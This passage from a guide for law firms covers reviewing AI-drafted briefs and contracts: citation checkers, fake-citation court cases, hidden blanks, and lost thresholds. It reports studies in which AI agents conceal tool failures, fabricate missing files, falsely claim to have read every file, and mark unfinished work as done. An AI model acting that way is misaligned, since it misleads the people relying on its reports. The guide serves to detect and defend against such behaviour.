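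Which errors are counted can change which checker looks best. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared checkers on references with 14 kinds of error, including real papers cited with wrong details. When the study counted flags on those real papers as false alarms, a different checker came first. Anybody comparing two products should first find out which errors each one counts.

### How automated checkers work

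The simplest checkers look up a source in an index. If the draft gives a DOI, the index returns a single record or nothing. If the draft gives only a title, the index returns several candidates and the checker picks the closest.

The program then compares the details in the draft with those in the record. It usually ignores capitals and punctuation and allows some differences in wording. To test their lookup tool, clibib, Rao and Callison-Burch split the two titles into words and dropped single letters and common words such as "of". They then divided the number of words the titles shared by the number of distinct words across both, and counted a score of 0.3 or more as a match.

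Applied to case names, that rule would accept the wrong *Himmelstein* case as a match. The false citation reduces to "Himmelstein", "Comcast" and "LLC". All three words are among the four left in the name of the credit-reporting case, so the score is 0.75. The case the lawyer meant to cite has a much longer name and shares only one word out of 12, so it scores 0.08. The researchers designed the rule for paper titles, which are usually more distinctive. A stricter threshold would reject more false matches, but also more real sources that the draft named slightly differently.

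The models in the study got the first author's surname right in 90.7% of references, but all the authors' surnames matched in only 79.6%. Just over a quarter of the additional mismatches came from formatting differences, such as the treatment of accents. A firm whose checker requires a perfect match will spend time reviewing these differences.

Neither lookup nor matching tests whether the source supports the claim. To test that, a program has to retrieve the source's text and ask a model whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The audit by Seo and colleagues worked roughly this way. Such a checker needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and the model can misread a passage. Quotations are easier to check because an ordinary text search is enough.

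The best recent measurements cover only lookup and matching. Kim and colleagues tested a DOI lookup, a range of language models and several combinations of models and databases on 1,119 references to papers, mostly in machine learning. More than half of the references were false, and the researchers had made most of these by altering the details of real papers. The DOI lookup caught 21.8% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real ones. It caught so few because it tested only whether the DOI worked and could not detect a real DOI attached to the wrong paper.

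Twelve language models judged the same references without looking anything up. They caught between 48% and 92% of the false references and wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real ones. In a separate test in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 96.7% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 60 of 1,023 real ones (5.9%).

A checker's catch rate is not very informative without its false-alarm rate. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a checker that flagged 94 of 100 known fake citations from papers at a machine-learning conference, mostly because the authors did not match. The test included no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have caught all 100.

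### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a brief has 58 citations and one of them is fake. A partner who picks 10 at random and checks them perfectly has a 10/58 chance of finding it, or 17%. The partner must check 29 for an even chance and 56 for a 95% chance. A spot check is much better at detecting a brief with many fakes. If 14 of 60 citations are fake, as in the first *Flycatcher* brief, a random 10 will include at least one fake about 95% of the time. A spot check is a reasonable way to decide whether to send a draft back, but a clean result is weak evidence that every citation is real.

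Now suppose the partner runs all 58 citations, one of which is fake, through a checker that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real sources. On average it will flag 0.95 fakes and 2.85 real sources, so only about a quarter of its flags will be right. The same checker's flags are more reliable when more of the citations are fake. With 14 fakes among 60 citations, it will flag an average of 13.3 fakes and 2.3 real sources, so about 85% of its flags will be right.

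If a share *p* of citations is fake, and a checker flags a share *c* of the fakes and a share *f* of the real sources, the share of its flags that are correct is *pc*/(*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to some of the measured rates. It assumes those rates would hold for these two briefs, which is doubtful for legal citations, so the table is most useful for showing how much the checkers differ.

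| Checker | Fakes caught | Real sources flagged | Flags that are right, 1 fake in 58 | Flags that are right, 14 fakes in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the text | 95% | 5% | 25% | 85% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 8% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookup | 47.6% | 5.0% | 14% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no lookup | 90.6% | 15.4% | 9% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 3% | 38% |
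| GPT-5.5, in *Source or It Didn't Happen* | 96.7% | 5.9% | 22% | 83% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate largely decides whether a checker is usable, but they have in mind a conference with thousands of submissions and few people to investigate the flags. ICLR, one such conference, used an automated checker in 2026 and reported a significant rate of false alarms. A law firm checking a single brief should accept more false alarms in return for a higher catch rate, because three false alarms might take 15 minutes to clear, while a missed fake could do the firm far more harm. Even so, a checker that flags half of the real sources saves little work compared with looking up every citation by hand.

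When a checker finds several fake citations in a draft, somebody should look up all the others too, because the checker may have missed some. If a draft contains 14 fakes and the checker has a 95% chance of catching each one independently, there is a 51% chance that it misses at least one (1 − 0.95^14).

A firm should also test its checker more than once. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, and the share of real sources it wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Rewording the prompt changed the false-alarm rates of the models they tried by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 also did worse on recent sources. It wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers in the main test but 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, probably because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake.

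### Asking a model to check its own citations

Without a database, a model asked whether the citations in its own draft are real can answer only from the training that produced them, so it may well confirm a case name it invented because the name still seems plausible. Asking can still help, since Opus caught most of the false references in the test without looking anything up. But others had prepared those references, and a model may do worse on its own inventions. Nearly all the models did worst on real titles with a word or two changed and on real papers listed with another paper's authors, which a model can spot only if it remembers the exact record.

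Correcting a false quotation is harder than detecting one, because the model needs the words of the opinion. If it has neither memorised nor retrieved them, it can only guess again.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reports that the lawyer in the *Brooks* case used Claude to write the brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who discovered that some of the quotations were false. The lawyer told Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. It contained the false quotations that Judge Edwards later found. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000, and according to The Straits Times, he also had to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

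The clerk's check had worked, but nobody repeated it after the text changed. Any new or altered citation has to go through all five steps again, even if the change was meant as a correction. The lawyer has since promised that a person with a law degree will check every citation and quotation just before filing.

*Flycatcher* is a more extreme case, though it's harder to interpret. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the lawyer's first brief did not exist, and the co-defendant's lawyer listed eight real cases that lacked the quotations attributed to them. The lawyer testified that he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors, but Failla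 found this incoherent and did not believe it.

The account of the three rounds is therefore the lawyer's own, and at least some of the rounds used products with access to legal databases. We cannot tell from the case how well a model checks its own text. If the account is true, a document can go through several AI tools and still contain citations that a simple search would have exposed.

He then filed two more documents with false citations, including the one to *Himmelstein*. In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against his client, so the client lost the case without a decision on its merits. National Law Review (2026) reports that in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had found the false citations.

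### Checking against an outside record

Automated checking can still help, because a program that consults an outside index has information that the model lacked when it wrote the draft. Rao and colleagues gave three models their link-testing tool, and even the one that improved least, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut its share of dead links from 4.9% to 0.8%. But the tool helps only if the model acts on its results. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

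When models revised their academic references against the records that clibib found, the share that were completely correct also rose, from 50.9% to 78.3%. This revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been correct. When the models used the tool while still searching and writing, that figure was 4.8%, so it seems better to check references in a separate step after finishing the draft.

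Two features of the experiment probably make these results look better than they should. The separate check started from the known web address or DOI of the right paper, but in ordinary use a checker has only the information in the draft. The researchers had also used clibib to build part of their answer key. The tool was least useful for the worst errors, fabricated details. When the models used it while writing, they corrected only 18.1% of these, compared with 49.2% of missing details, because a lookup cannot help much if it starts from the wrong paper.

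Access to databases can lead a checker to flag more real references as false. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 call a lookup tool, it caught nearly every false reference, but it also flagged 43.1% of the real ones, more than three times as many as without the tool. It tended to call a reference false after one search found nothing. No database covers everything, and 11.1% of the clibib lookups in the other study found no record, although every paper in it was real. A match is stronger evidence that a reference is real than a failed search is that it is false. When Naser had a second model search the web for 75 references that an automated check had confirmed, the model judged all 75 to be real.

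It is better to apply fixed rules first and use a model only for the cases they leave unresolved. Kim and colleagues used a program to compare every reference with database records, and sent only the uncertain ones to a model with lookup tools. The combination caught 99.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. In the brief with one fake among 58 citations, about a third of its flags would be right. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they describe these figures as an upper bound. They also recommend that when a source is missing from only one database, the checker should refer it to a person instead of flagging it as false.

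This suggests that a firm could use software to check that sources exist and that names and quotations are correct, and have a person settle whatever the software cannot find. Charlotin is testing an AI tool to help lawyers with such checks, but The Straits Times reports that he cannot guarantee it will not make mistakes. Somebody still has to read each source that the draft relies on. National Law Review notes that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* would have broken the federal rule on court filings even if Failla had believed everything he told her, because he submitted cases that he had not read.

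## How to find blanks and unfinished work that the draft hides

Checking every citation in the model's Orrin passage would remove *Halvorsen* but not the claim that Delaware law governs the licence, because that claim cites no source. To recognise the claim as a guess, a reviewer has to know that the governing law was missing when drafting began.

### Five ways to handle a missing fact

A model that lacks a fact can respond in five ways.

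| Response | Example for the Orrin licence | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Which state's law governs the licence?" | The fact is missing |
| Leave a placeholder | "[Governing law not known]" | The fact is missing, and where it matters |
| State an assumption | "I have assumed that Delaware law governs." | The model guessed, and what it guessed |
| Fill the blank silently | "Delaware law governs the licence." | Nothing about the gap |
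| Write around it | "Under the applicable law, the merger should not need Orrin's consent." | Nothing about the gap |

The last two produce a silently resolved placeholder. Writing around the gap is harder to spot because the sentence contains no specific fact that could be wrong. Some law must apply to the licence, so "the applicable law" looks safe, but the conclusion still depends on which law applies.

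The best of the other three depends on the fact and on who is available to answer. An agent working overnight can't wait for a reply about one contract before it summarises the other 39. An assumption is reasonable if the fact is easy to change later, but a placeholder is safer if the advice depends on the fact.

### Tests with missing files and broken tools

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. In some tasks, the model had to answer a question from an attached file, but the tool for reading the file returned an error. GPT-5 then judged whether the final answer disclosed the problem. A guess counted as honest if the model gave any hint that it was guessing.

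| Problem | What the model did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the information | Answered without saying so | 76.4% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one was beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There was no tool for downloading a document | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% |
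| The document to download did not exist | Did not report that it was missing | 60.7% |

The third problem could easily arise in a data room. Suppose the signed Orrin licence won't open and the same folder holds an earlier draft that names Delaware law. An agent could summarise the draft as if it were the signed licence, and the summary would look as well sourced as the other 39.

When the document did not exist, the models wrote one in 45.0% of tasks and passed it off as the real file. A reviewer who checked only that the folder contained the right file name would have missed the fabrication.

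All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may be too high for current ones. Progress has also been uneven. GPT-5 always reported when a document did not exist, but it did not report the problem in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken reading tool. Guo and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to reduce deception.

Models report a failure much more reliably when the tool returns an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by asking it for facts such as an account balance, making it call a tool, and having the tool return something useless. With a prompt typical of commercial products, the model either gave a value it could not support or gave a false reason for withholding it in 14.1% of cases. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened in 45.3% of cases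 when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. The 45.3% includes answers that repeated the redaction mark as if it were the value, which a reader would probably notice.

The Orrin licence is a quiet failure because the file opens normally but stops at page 11. In the experiment, data that broke off early misled the model only 3.5% of the time, but the break came exactly where the value should have been. A break may be harder to notice in a contract that ends neatly at the foot of a page. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting quiet failures into reported errors before the data reaches the model, though they have not tested this. For a data room, that could mean first running a program that reports missing pages, blank scans and locked documents.

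### Why models hide gaps

Instructions can make a model more likely to hide gaps. If a firm asks for "a clean draft with no brackets or notes" and nobody is available to answer questions, the model can't flag a gap with a bracket, a note or a question. The closest evidence comes from tasks in which Guo and colleagues required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. When they dropped that requirement, the share of answers that hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A contract-summary form with a compulsory box for governing law may also encourage hiding, so the form should accept "not found" as an entry.

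Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and told it that a redacted, empty or unreadable result counted as a failure. The rate of false answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. When the model left out the status line, nearly half of its answers were fabricated, so a missing line was also a warning sign.

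The experiment mostly used one small model and artificial tools, and a larger model from the same family judged the answers. A contract is also much longer than an account record, and the model may not notice that something is missing from it. But the change takes only a few lines of instructions and is worth trying. General instructions help less reliably. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problem, the rate of hidden failures fell by 33 to 48 percentage points, but it was still 25% for the best model and 50% for the worst.

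Training may create the same pressure on a larger scale. Most tests score a guess above "I don't know", and Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that something similar happens with whole tasks. If the grader can't tell whether the model did the work, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that presents the work as complete. This makes little difference on an easy task, because the model does the work and reports it truthfully. But a long, tedious task takes far more effort to do, and claiming to have done it takes no more effort than for an easy one.

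The researchers did not test this explanation, but they point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reported reducing those claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

### Models that flag too much

A model can also leave gaps in the wrong place, or flag things it should have settled itself. *DrafterBench* (Li, Dong and Shao, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on 1,920 instructions for revising engineering drawings. Half of the instructions lacked something essential, such as the text to add. The prompt included an instruction to record such gaps in a log, without guessing, and continue with the next task. The models often asked the user a question or put a placeholder in the drawing instead. Five of the six scored between 10 and 21 points lower on the incomplete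 instructions than on the complete ones.

A law firm might welcome a placeholder it hadn't asked for, but in an automated process with nobody watching, nobody supplies the missing information and the placeholder may end up in the finished drawing. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a model has recorded every gap where the instructions required, and should check the text, the notes and any log.

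OpenAI's o1 was the exception. It used the log well, but sometimes unnecessarily. Told to rotate a table "by a noticeable angle", it logged the angle as missing, although it was supposed to choose a sensible one. Other models copied the vague wording into the drawing commands. Asked for a "general font color", they set the colour to "general color". The equivalent in a contract would be a model that is told to choose a reasonable notice period and writes a clause requiring "a reasonable notice period".

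Unnecessary flags waste a reviewer's time and make the important ones easier to miss. It helps to tell the agent which facts it must never guess, such as parties, dates, sums and governing law, and which details it may choose.

### Claims to have read everything

The Calder agent only has to read 40 contracts, which is tedious but possible. OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, tests what agents report after similar work. In each of its five tasks, an agent has to write a short report on a large set of readable files. The researchers planted defects that a careful review of the files should find.

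| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next period of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the first three tasks, which involve reviewing code, leaving 1,140 runs. Each of the eight proprietary models could process all of a task's files at once, so none of them had to skip files for lack of room. The prompts did not pressure the models to mislead, and they asked each model to explain how it had decided what to review.

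The researchers recorded everything the agents' tools returned. They counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous test, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each of those 774 reports with the list of unopened files. The agent falsely claimed to have read everything in 409 reports (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in only 152 (19.6%). The first two groups together made 80.4% of the reports misleading. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. It was 93.6% across the three GPT-5.6 models, even though OpenAI released them after it had begun rewarding models for admitting failure.

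Some of the false claims were specific. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 "in full". Claude Opus 5 left 46 of 221 modules unopened and described its review as "not a sample". One of those 46 contained the only planted defect it missed.

Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs, but it had opened only 21. If an agent says it has "covered" or "evaluated" 40 contracts, a reviewer should ask whether it read all of them.

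A good disclosure identifies what the agent did not read. In another run, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and added, "The 113 unread carried/ proofs are the main gap in what I'm telling you." A reviewer can then assign someone to read those 113 proofs.

The false claims mattered because those reviews also missed more defects.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
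| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed to have read everything | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The first group had skipped files, so the difference does not show that the false claim caused the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were harder to find. Their reviews were no more thorough, but the reader knew that more work was needed.

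An agent can open a file and still miss a problem in it. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. In the proof task, some agents restated a faulty step in its usual, correct form and then approved the proof. A model summarising a contract could make the same mistake. If the Orrin licence lacked the common phrase "by operation of law", the model might add it from memory.

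Dividing the work among several agents improved coverage. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the main agent can assign work to. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 in 600 to 195 in 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183. A firm with a large data room may therefore want to use subagents, but it still needs to check what they read.

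None of the five tasks is legal work, and three are code reviews. The planning task is probably the nearest to due diligence, because the agent had to write a brief from hundreds of short documents. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The 67.9% figure is therefore not a forecast for a review of 40 contracts.

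The 80.4% depended on a model's judgment, unlike the count of unopened files. Opus 4.8 judged each of the 774 reports eight times and reached the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. The judge was consistent, but it could have repeated the same mistake eight times.

### Requests marked as done

An agent can also finish a job without doing everything the instructions asked. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents using real correspondence between the US securities regulator, the SEC, and companies that were mostly preparing to sell shares to the public. SEC staff read a company's draft filing and send comments, and the company's lawyers reply and amend the filing. The researchers reconstructed 380 rounds of this process from 96 companies, with one agent as the SEC reviewer and another as the company's lawyer.

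The lawyer agent has to give each comment one of four labels:

- *revised*, if it changed the filing;
- *explained*, if it answered the comment without changing the filing;
- *information requested*, if it needs a fact from the company;
- *declined*, if the comment does not apply.

The reviewing agent then marks the comment as resolved, unresolved or awaiting company information. The last status keeps a missing fact on the list after the lawyer agent has done everything else it can. The reviewing agent may use that status only if all the remaining work depends on unavailable facts, so one missing figure can't delay corrections that are ready to make.

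Missing facts are common in this work, where 50.5% of the 6,099 separate requirements in the SEC's comments needed information from the company. Many comments contained several requirements, so a single label for the whole comment can hide a partial answer. For example, a lawyer might explain why revenue rose but not add the explanation to the filing, which the SEC had also requested. The test therefore checks each requirement in the document where it belongs, and gives no credit for a promise to amend the filing until the amendment appears there.

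Every system finished at least 99.2% of the rounds, but none met all the requirements in more than 5.3% of them. Hidden blanks account for only part of this gap. The agents had to find the problems themselves, without seeing the SEC's real comments. In the system that met the most requirements, 87.6% of the unmet requirements concerned problems that the reviewing agent never raised. Of the 2,248 requirements that its comments did cover, 543 were still unmet. A model graded the results, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well it agreed with human graders.

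Coding agents can also report work as finished when it isn't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies agents' false claims about their own work and finds that 69.3% of these claims overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong branch (a separate copy of the code), so they never reached the proposal that the user wanted updated. A reviewer who receives an amended contract with a note saying "all comments addressed" should therefore check each comment against the contract and treat the note only as a guide.

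### Before drafting, list the open items

These findings suggest that the reviewer should compare the draft with records that the drafting model did not write. The first is a list of open items, which somebody should make before drafting starts.

The entries come from the instructions, the blanks in any template, and a check of the source files for missing pages or attachments. For the Orrin licence, the list might look like this:

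| Open item | Why it matters | Who will settle it | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Decides whether the merger needs Orrin's consent | The junior lawyer will ask the seller by Friday | Leave a placeholder and give the result under Delaware and New Jersey law |
| Pages after page 11 | May contain other limits on the merger | Same request | State that the summary covers pages 1 to 11 |
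| How to measure the $250,000 | Decides which contracts go on the schedule | The partner will decide before the schedule goes out | Use payments in the last financial year and say so |

The firm could ask the agent to search the files and list the necessary facts it cannot find. It is probably better to do this as a separate job, before asking for a draft. When Guo and colleagues asked three models only to download a document, with no second task to follow, the models' rates of failing to report the problem fell by 20, 14 and 3 percentage points. The improvement was modest and the models still fabricated files, so a person should check the agent's list and keep a copy that the agent cannot edit.

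### Ask for a provenance table with the draft

A provenance table lists the source of every figure, name, date and authority in the draft. Each row should give the file, the page or clause, and the exact supporting words. The instructions should require the agent to write "not found" when it has no source, because the experiment by Sethi and colleagues suggests that a model is more likely to report a failure if it has a set way to do so.

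Suppose the firm had asked for a table with the model's version of the Orrin passage. It might contain these rows:

| Statement in the draft | Source given by the agent | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The licence bars assignment "by operation of law or otherwise" | Orrin licence, clause 12.3 | The words are in the clause |
| Delaware law governs | Orrin licence, general clauses | The file stops before the general clauses |
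| Delaware law does not require consent | *Halvorsen*, Del. Ch. 2016 | No database contains the case |

The second row shows that a model can invent a source for the table as easily as a fact for the draft. The table is still useful because the false entry tells the reviewer exactly where to look, and opening the file takes a minute. The reviewer should also check the file's name and version, in case the agent used an earlier draft of the licence.

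Software can do much of this work if the table gives exact quotations, because a program can search the files for them. If it found the quotations for 220 of the 240 facts in the earlier example, a person would have 20 left to trace, which would take about 40 minutes instead of eight hours. Somebody would still need to read the clauses that the advice depends on. Quotations also guard against summaries that describe the usual clause when the contract contains a different one.

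### Compare the list with the delivered text

For each open item, the reviewer should find where the draft covers it and check what has changed since the list was made. The result is acceptable if a new document or decision has supplied the answer, if the draft still marks the gap, or if the draft no longer needs the fact and a note explains why. If the draft contains an answer but nobody has received new information, the model probably guessed.

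Searching for square brackets misses any placeholder that was silently resolved. For the Orrin licence, the reviewer could also search for "law", "govern" and "consent", which would find both "Delaware law governs" and "under the applicable law". It also helps to count the open items. If the list had 12, no answers have arrived and the draft marks only nine, the reviewer needs to find out what happened to the other three.

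The list can't include a gap that nobody noticed before drafting. To find such gaps, the reviewer should mark every specific value in the draft, including names of people, companies and states as well as numbers and dates. Any value without a row in the provenance table needs a source. The reviewer shouldn't rely on hesitant wording to spot guesses, because Sethi and colleagues found only one response out of 5,111 that gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

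Neither check is enough by itself. Tracing values would find "Delaware" even if the governing law had never been on the list. But "the applicable law" contains no value to trace, so only the list would catch it.

### Check what the agent opened

If an agent says it has reviewed 40 contracts, the reviewer should compare that claim with the agent's log, which records each tool it used and what the tool returned. The reviewer should check whether the log contains the text of each contract from the first page to the last. A list of file names, or a keyword search that returned one line from each file, does not show that the agent read the contracts. If the agent used subagents, the reviewer should check their logs too.

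If the log shows that the agent opened only 34 of the 40 contracts, the firm knows which six summaries to reject. Without the log, a partner who picked 10 summaries at random would have about an 85% chance of including at least one of the six, but would still have to recognise it as unsupported and then find the others. A firm choosing a drafting system should therefore ask whether it can see the log and, if it can't, treat every claim of a complete review as unverified.

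If files are missing from the log, the fix is to have the agent or a person read them and then check the log again. Asking the agent whether it is sure only produces another unverified claim.

The open-items list reveals the mistake about the Orrin licence, because it records the governing law as unknown and no document has arrived to settle it. The log check would have missed the mistake. The log would show that the agent opened the file and received all 11 pages, so a claim to have read everything in the folder would be true. After finding the mistake, the reviewer should put the placeholder back, delete the conclusion that depended on Delaware law and make sure somebody has asked the seller for the missing pages.

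If the seller can't find them, the partner can still close the item by deciding how to proceed, perhaps asking for Orrin's consent regardless of which law applies. The memo should then include a note to the buyer that nobody established the governing law.

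## How to find thresholds and other conditions the draft left out

Putting the governing law back in brackets fixes one fault in the model's draft for Calder, but the warranty still lacks its $250,000 threshold. The warranty cites no authority and contains no guess to trace, and it would be fine in a deal without a threshold. The reviewer therefore has to start from the instructions and sources and find where the draft deals with each point.

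An example in *PLAWBENCH*, a set of Chinese legal tasks, shows how much a list of required points can change the assessment of an answer (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The answer concerned the property of a couple who divorced but went on living together. It scored 76.5 out of 80 when assessed without the list and 49 when assessed with it, largely because of what it left out, including the statute on dividing jointly owned property. The researchers chose this example to make their case, so the gap may be wider than usual.

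### What a materiality threshold does

A threshold in a contract warranty limits what the seller promises. With the $250,000 threshold, Calder's seller can leave a $9,000 cleaning contract off the schedule without breaking the promise.

The threshold in a disclosure schedule determines which items go on the list, and it has to match the threshold in the warranty. If the seller warrants that the schedule lists every contract but it lists only the large ones, the buyer can prove the breach by comparing the schedule with the contracts in the data room.

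In a financial audit, materiality is a judgment about which errors would matter to people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start with a percentage, such as 5% of profit. The SEC's staff accept this as a first step, but in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999) they warn companies and auditors not to rely on a percentage alone. A smaller misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement. Auditors also have to consider whether several small misstatements add up to a large one. An audit memo that dismisses every error below 5% leaves out these other conditions.

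The parties to a contract can agree on a plain number as a threshold. That number is easier to check than an audit judgment, provided the clause includes it.

### Four ways to lose a threshold

| What goes wrong | Wording in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The draft drops the threshold | "Schedule 4 lists every contract to which the Company is a party." | The warranty covers all 40 contracts |
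| The draft softens it into "material" | "Schedule 4 lists every material contract." | Nobody can say how many contracts it covers |
| The draft applies a total to each item | "The Buyer may claim only for a loss of more than $100,000." | Many small losses go unpaid |
| The draft measures the wrong quantity | "Schedule 4 lists every contract with an annual licence fee of more than $250,000." | Some large contracts drop off the schedule |

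The word "material" is harmless if the contract defines it, so a reviewer who sees "Material Contract" should look for the figure in the definitions. Without a definition, the parties will be left to argue about the threshold after a dispute starts, when the seller will say that a $400,000 contract was immaterial to a business of Calder's size and the buyer will say the opposite.

In an example of the third error, the parties also agree that the buyer may claim only once its total losses exceed $100,000. The buyer then suffers ten losses of $60,000 each. It can claim under the agreed term because its losses total $600,000, but it recovers nothing under the wording in the table because no single loss is large enough. Some contracts set a minimum for each claim, so the clause looks normal, and a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the clause with the instructions.

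The fourth error is easy to make because "worth more than $250,000 a year" doesn't specify what to measure. Calder paid Orrin $310,000 last year. If $190,000 of that was the licence fee and the rest was for support, a clause that counts only licence fees leaves Orrin out.

A model's training may encourage some of these errors. Mik (2026), a contract-law scholar, argues in *Contractual Deepfakes* that models often ignore or misread the prompt and fall back on word patterns they learned in training. Many contracts mention "material contracts", but far fewer contain the figure these parties chose. Mik concludes that language models cannot draft contracts suited to specific transactions. The Calder example doesn't require a conclusion that strong. A model can write a clause with a dollar figure, but the firm needs it to do so every time.

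### Who bears the added risk

Nine of the 40 contracts exceed $250,000. Without the threshold, the warranty also covers the other 31 and any contract that isn't in the data room.

The seller bears most of the added risk, because it has to reimburse the buyer for losses if the schedule is incomplete. Forgetting the cleaning contract would cost the buyer almost nothing. But suppose Calder has a $60,000 contract that gives a distributor exclusive rights in Germany, where the buyer had planned to sell itself. The buyer can claim that loss from the seller if the warranty has no threshold, but has to absorb it if the threshold is there, because the seller then made no promise to list the contract.

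Although this error favors the buyer, the seller's lawyers will probably notice it, strike the sentence out and read the rest of the draft with more suspicion. If they don't notice, the seller may later ask a court to correct the mistake, using emails about the $250,000 figure as evidence. If the agent made the same mistake when drafting for a seller, it would expose the firm's own client.

The opposite error leaves required contracts off the schedule. If the agent counts only licence fees, the schedule has eight entries and omits a contract that may require Orrin's consent to the merger. If the warranty's threshold is based on total payments, as the firm intended, the seller has breached the warranty and the buyer has a claim, though perhaps only after it has paid for the company. The buyer has no claim under the warranty if that threshold is also based only on licence fees, because the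 omission is then not a breach.

A threshold can leave out a lot even when the draft states it correctly. The 31 smaller contracts could together be worth up to $7.75 million a year (31 × $250,000). The buyer may be willing to accept that, but it should do so knowingly.

### Generated clauses without firm limits

Two recent studies come close to measuring lost thresholds. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) asked four small, cheap models to write 22 kinds of contract clause for deals with businesses, consumers and governments. A panel of three models graded each clause on nine aspects of quality, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to end in litigation). Each clause's final grade was its worst grade on any aspect.

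| Final grade | Meaning | Share of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready to use | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or possibly unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5 | Highly dangerous | Under 0.1% |

Scoring a clause by its worst grade makes sense for omissions. A clause with a 1 on eight aspects and a 4 on the ninth would average 1.3, but good grammar doesn't make up for a missing cap on liability. But a single mistaken grade can give a good clause a bad score.

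Many of the faults were missing limits. Insurance clauses lacked a minimum amount of cover. Security clauses required "industry-standard security measures" without identifying the standard. A cap on liability was based on the fees paid under the agreement but omitted the exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality. One clause on jurisdiction used the words "This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law" instead of naming a jurisdiction.

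The percentages say little about how often a stronger model would lose a threshold. Each prompt targeted a known weakness, and the panel judged the clauses against general standards of legal drafting instead of a client's list of conditions. People reviewed only about a tenth of the results. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.4 Nano received a 4 or 5 for 12.8% of its clauses, while the other three received one for between 25% and 28%. (The shares in the table come from 8,869 clauses, although the paper gives the total as 8,956 elsewhere.)

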